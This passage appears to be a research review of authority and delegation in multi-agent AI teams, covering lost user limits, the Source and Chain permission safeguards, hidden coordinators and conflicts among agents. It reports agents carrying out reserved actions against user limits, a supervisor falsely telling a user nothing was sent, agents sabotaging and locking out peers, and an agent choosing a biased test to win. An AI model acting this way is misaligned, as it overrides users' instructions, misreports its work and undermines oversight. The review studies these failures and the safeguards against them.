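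Five models did the tasks alone, in networks of peers that hand work to each other, and in trees where supervisors pass work down to workers. These supervisors are orchestrators, so the results concern appointed authority. Single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, peer networks in 0.7% and supervised teams in 11.7%. Supervised teams also completed all the required steps more often, in 97.1% of tasks compared with about 86% for the others. Both figures rose with the number of levels:

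| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks with a reserved action carried out | Tasks with all required steps done |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Eight peers | 8 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 3 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 7 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 15 | 19.8% | 98.6% |

The third level raised the completion rate by half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorised actions by eight points. A designer using only the last column would choose the arrangement with the highest rate of unauthorised actions.

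In one run, a school had asked a clinic for a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review the packet before anything left the clinic. The top supervisor passed this limit on correctly to two team supervisors, but one of them forwarded an empty message to its workers. The workers reconstructed the goal, wrote a plan that ended with sending the record to the school, and sent it twice. The other team's workers received the limit intact and stopped at the draft. The top supervisor then told the user that nothing had been sent.

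Agents that refuse most requests that are plainly unsafe, even from a superior, may still make this kind of mistake. Sending a record to a school is ordinary, and it was wrong at that moment only because of the user's instruction.

### Whether the limits really get lost

A language model judged whether each team had weakened or dropped the user's limit while passing it to the workers. Xu and colleagues report that 88% of these losses happened at the first handoff. Three quarters of those losses come from teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figure mostly describes how that model delegates. The counts also include 733 losses for Qwen3.7 Plus, although the loss rates reported for it elsewhere in the paper imply about 55.

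Lost limits explain only some of the violations. In three-level teams on Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents carried out a reserved action in 23% of tasks, but the judge found a lost limit in only 1%. In at least 22% of tasks, agents overstepped a limit that had apparently reached them. When Xu and colleagues compared the judge with human labels, it missed about one loss in six, far too few to explain the gap. Teams on GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, lost the limit in 44.7% of tasks but acted against it in 0.6%, presumably because Sol workers hold back even when nobody has told them to.

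Xu and colleagues also put a Sol supervisor in charge of teams of the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano. With two levels, these mixed teams carried out reserved actions in 32% of tasks, compared with 7.7% for all-Nano teams and 1.5% for all-Sol teams. This fits the idea that Sol drops the limit and Nano then acts without it. But with only one level, the mixed teams lost the limit in 57% of tasks and carried out reserved actions in only 2.7%, while all-Nano teams lost it in 1% and carried out reserved actions in 6%. The danger of losing the limit therefore depends on how the team is arranged, and can be small.

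Supervised teams also made more tool calls, about 69 per task with three levels, compared with about 10 for eight peers. The number of calls can't fully explain the overstepping, because about 1.1% of the supervised teams' calls were reserved actions, compared with 0.12% for the peers. Differences in the prompts may explain some of the gap in both completion and overstepping. The supervisors' prompts included an instruction to call any tool that still seemed useful before finishing, and the workers' prompts included one to complete their assignments from end to end. The peers' prompts had neither instruction.

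In Wang and colleagues' flat forum teams, every agent had the task prompt, so the self-appointed coordinator, agent_2, could not keep the user's limits from its peers by leaving them out of a post. But a peer might still mistake a coordinator's order for the user's permission. Xu and colleagues exclude this by definition: delegation can copy or narrow the authority the user granted, but agreement among agents can't add to it. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents in a flat team follow that rule.

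### Two ways to enforce the limits

Xu and colleagues tested two safeguards, which they call Source and Chain. Source keeps the user's limits outside the team. Before work starts, a separate agent reads the original request and writes a rule for every tool, stating what the team may use it for and when. The system then compares each call with the rule. It scores the scope as 0 if the call matches the request, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it doesn't match. It scores the timing as 0 if the action is allowed now, 1 if it needs approval and 2 if it is never allowed. The verdict is

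verdict = max(scope, timing)

where 0 lets the call through, 1 asks the user and 2 blocks the call. Paying a vendor from the prepared batch matches the request but needs approval, so the verdict is max(0, 1) = 1 and the system asks. It makes no difference which agent ordered the payment or what it told the worker.

Chain starts from the same rules but passes them down through the team. At each handoff, a model adjusts the rules to the subtask without seeing the user's original request. Ordinary code blocks any change that would loosen the rules, so no agent can gain permissions through delegation.

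| Team's model | Overstepping, no safeguard | With Source | With Chain | Change in completion, Source | Change in completion, Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0% | +0.7 points | −6.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
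| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Chain almost eliminates overstepping, but it also blocks much of the work the user asked for. With Qwen, it blocked more than half of the required calls that agents attempted. Mistakes accumulate under Chain because agents can remove permissions at each handoff but can't restore them. If each handoff wrongly removes a needed permission 10% of the time, the permission will be missing after three handoffs 27% of the time.

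Source is probably more effective than it looks in the table. No user was present, so a program approved every request for confirmation, and most of the remaining reserved actions happened after such an approval. Xu and colleagues rescored the same runs as if a user had refused every request. Overstepping fell to 0.1% of tasks or less, and completion fell by a further 1.1 points at most, except with Sol, where it fell by 5.8 points. A real user would approve some requests and refuse others, so the result should lie between these two cases.

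The main doubt about Source is whether it would work as well on ordinary requests, because every task in the experiment states what the user wants to reserve. Someone who writes "sort out the invoices" may not have decided whether that includes paying them, and no rule can recover a limit the user never gave. An agent using Source would have to guess or ask, and a user who gets too many questions may start saying yes to all of them.

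### Coordinators that the team cannot see

Designers sometimes hide the coordinator from the workers as well as from the user. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) compared teams under a visible leader, teams under a hidden coordinator and flat teams in 365 runs, each with five agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hidden coordinator edited and redistributed messages, which the workers saw as automatic updates to team policy.

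In one part of the study, an automated building manager made increasingly coercive demands on the agents, including sexual ones. Fukui measured what he calls dissociation with an index:

DI = z(share of private monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the average of all runs. Among teams with long ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 with a hidden coordinator, −0.34 with a visible leader and −0.08 with no leader. The gap between the hidden-coordinator and visible-leader teams is almost one standard deviation and is unlikely to be due to chance.

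The meaning of the gap is much less certain. A team that protects its members and refuses to produce sexual material scores as more dissociated, although most users would prefer that team. The hidden coordinator also raises the index directly, because its prompt keeps it behind the scenes and so it writes more in private. It differed from its own workers far more than those workers differed from workers under a visible leader. The two kinds of leader also had different powers. The visible one signed its summaries and made final decisions, while the hidden one changed what the others read, so visibility alone may not explain the difference.

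In the other part, the teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors, and every team found at least one. Fukui concludes that tests of output can't detect the distortion inside the team. But if all teams pass, the test may be too easy to detect harm, or there may be no harm to detect. The preregistration is also weaker than usual, because Fukui registered the study after collecting the data for the first part, though before analysing any of it. All the results come from one model playing five scripted characters. The study is a reason to investigate hidden coordinators further, but it isn't good evidence that they damage a team.

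### Control that nobody accepts

A coordinator can also exceed its authority by force. The clearest examples come from Anthropic's experiment in which three agents had four hours to follow conflicting instructions to rewrite a program. The agents did not know about each other at first, and they had no shared goal because at most one of them could do what its user had asked.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, disguised some of their actions and tried to shut each other out of the machine. Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups: those that ended by force, when one agent locked out the others; by passivity, when all but one gave up; or by truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop; and those that never settled.

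Nearly all the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while the two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, though the Mythos models often locked the other agents out first.

Control won by force is fragile because the other agents have not agreed to it. They keep looking for a way back in, so the winning agent has to keep them out. It can finish its own version of the program, but without the other two agents' help. In the groundwater run, by contrast, agent_4 stopped submitting because a peer asked it to, and agent_2 did not need to watch it.

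A truce between agents doesn't necessarily respect their users' instructions either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep the fastest version. In one of them, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The others lost, conceded the codebase and gave up on what their users had asked for. All three agents had accepted the procedure, which gave the winner authority among them, but no user had agreed that a speed test could cancel their instructions. In other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide, which is slower but leaves the decision with someone entitled to make it.

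### When nobody is in charge of a boundary

Too little authority can also cause a team to fail. In Destefanis and Aste's invoice task, the teams of eight that never agreed on rounding failed all ten runs. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine of ten runs on the same eight steps, and the teams of four sent fewer messages than the teams of eight.

The specification already answered the question, but the answer was split between two agents' instructions. One agent was told to pass the tax on without rounding it, and the next was told to round every figure once, at the end. Rounding at the wrong point changes the result. If an item costs 10.004 and the tax on it is 0.804, rounding each first gives 10.00 + 0.80 = 10.80, while adding first gives 10.808, which rounds to 10.81. The tests required exact matches, so a one-cent difference was enough to fail. In the smaller teams, one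 agent had both steps and could see how the two instructions fit together.

Teams can divide work finely without this problem. On a longer chain, all 20 teams of sixteen agents succeeded, though each agent again had only one step. The problem therefore seems to come from the one convention that no agent was responsible for.

Destefanis and Aste conclude that every interface needs an owner, which is a reasonable reading of the failures, but they did not test it. Giving one agent both steps would probably work, because the smaller teams did this and nearly always passed. Naming an owner without giving it the other half of the specification might not work, since the owner could confidently pick the wrong rule.

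### Putting a lead in charge

Adding a leader is the obvious remedy when nobody takes responsibility. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together*, using agents that share a resource but serve different users, unlike a flat team with one goal.

In the main test, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs overnight, and all the jobs drew on one shared budget that was too small for them. The score is the value of the completed work as a share of the value the best possible plan would have produced. Teams without a lead scored 30% with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent serving all the researchers scored 64% and 32%, respectively.

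Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models overstepped by stopping or cutting back a peer's jobs without its consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while agents on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so here too, looking only at scores could miss something the users would object to. A Claude model judged what counted as consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.

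They then added a lead with no jobs of its own. In some teams only the lead could change jobs, while in others it could only advise. Both kinds of lead improved the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. A lead can help a great deal here because a team that spreads its budget evenly may finish nothing. If three jobs need 40 million tokens each and the budget is 100 million, equal shares leave all three incomplete, while dropping one job leaves enough tokens to complete the other two.

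Adding two instructions to one about ranking jobs by value made almost no difference, changing the average score by less than one point. The first added instruction told the lead to give up any reserve by a fixed time, and the second told the agents to follow the lead's allocation without reopening the argument.

With the ranking instruction, leads did better than the single agent in teams of four and eight. Every lead's prompt warned against equal shares, though, and the single agent's didn't, so this doesn't show that a team with a lead is better than one agent. The finding that advisory leads helped is more interesting, because they had no exclusive control, much like a self-appointed coordinator. But the researchers had told their agents to go with the lead's decisions, an endorsement that a self-appointed coordinator doesn't get.

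### When a lead doesn't help

In another test, four agents each had to get a software fix into a shared release within 105 minutes. In the hardest version, they shared one machine for running the checks, and the fixes needed 130 minutes on it, so one fix had to be left out. The lead could direct the others but could not stop them from merging their own work. The scores are again shares of the best possible result:

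| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all four users | 79% | 79% |
| Team without a lead | 65% | 55% |
| Lead without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Lead, everyone knows the priority order | 45% | 67% |
| Lead, known order, lowest fix dropped at once | 95% | 96% |
| No lead, known order | 97% | 67% |
| No lead, known order, lowest fix dropped at once | 83% | 95% |

A lead without guidance made both models' teams worse. The teams no longer needed a lead to do well once they knew which fixes mattered most and, for Sonnet 5, were also told to drop the last one. Several of these rows rest on only four or five runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the low scores under unguided leads are less likely to be.

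The instruction to release resources may have helped a little more here. Paliskara and colleagues first tried nine combinations of leads and general written guidance, none of which included the priority order. Only two clearly beat the plain team, both with Opus 5 on the hardest version. One had a lead with the instruction to release unused machine time. The other had no lead but had a written charter telling the four agents to treat the fixes as a single release.

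Sole control also failed when the lead hadn't received the information it needed. In a third test, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed it before reading the message. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs that had failed, letting only a lead place the order worked about as well as simply trying again:

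| Change when repeating a failed run | Opus 5 honoured the request | Sonnet 5 honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Like Source, the check on unread messages doesn't depend on an agent remembering what someone else wanted. Both act just before a step that is hard to undo. They also work even when no one knows who leads the team, which is useful if the leader can change during a run.

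### Remedies without a test so far

A coordinator could attach the user's original request, word for word, to every assignment. This is easy to do and should prevent supervisors from forwarding empty messages. Xu and colleagues did not test it on its own. It may help less than Source, since their Gemini teams often overstepped limits that had apparently reached the workers intact. It might help more in teams led by Sol, which lost the limits much more often.

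Many other proposals are for organisations that run teams of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort controls by who can apply them. A company that runs every agent in a system can set rules for all of them, including approval checkpoints in the code around each model. When its agents work with another company's, it can't set rules for all of them and depends on shared rules. The report doesn't test which controls work best, but it helps explain where Source would be practical, since Source requires someone who can intercept every agent's calls.

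None of the tested safeguards has yet been tried against a self-appointed coordinator. Source should carry over most easily, because it checks each action regardless of who ordered it. But because it only blocks forbidden actions, it can't detect when one agent has talked another out of work the user wanted done. When agent_2 told agent_4 to stop submitting, agent_4 complied by doing nothing for fifty minutes, so Source would have had no call to check.
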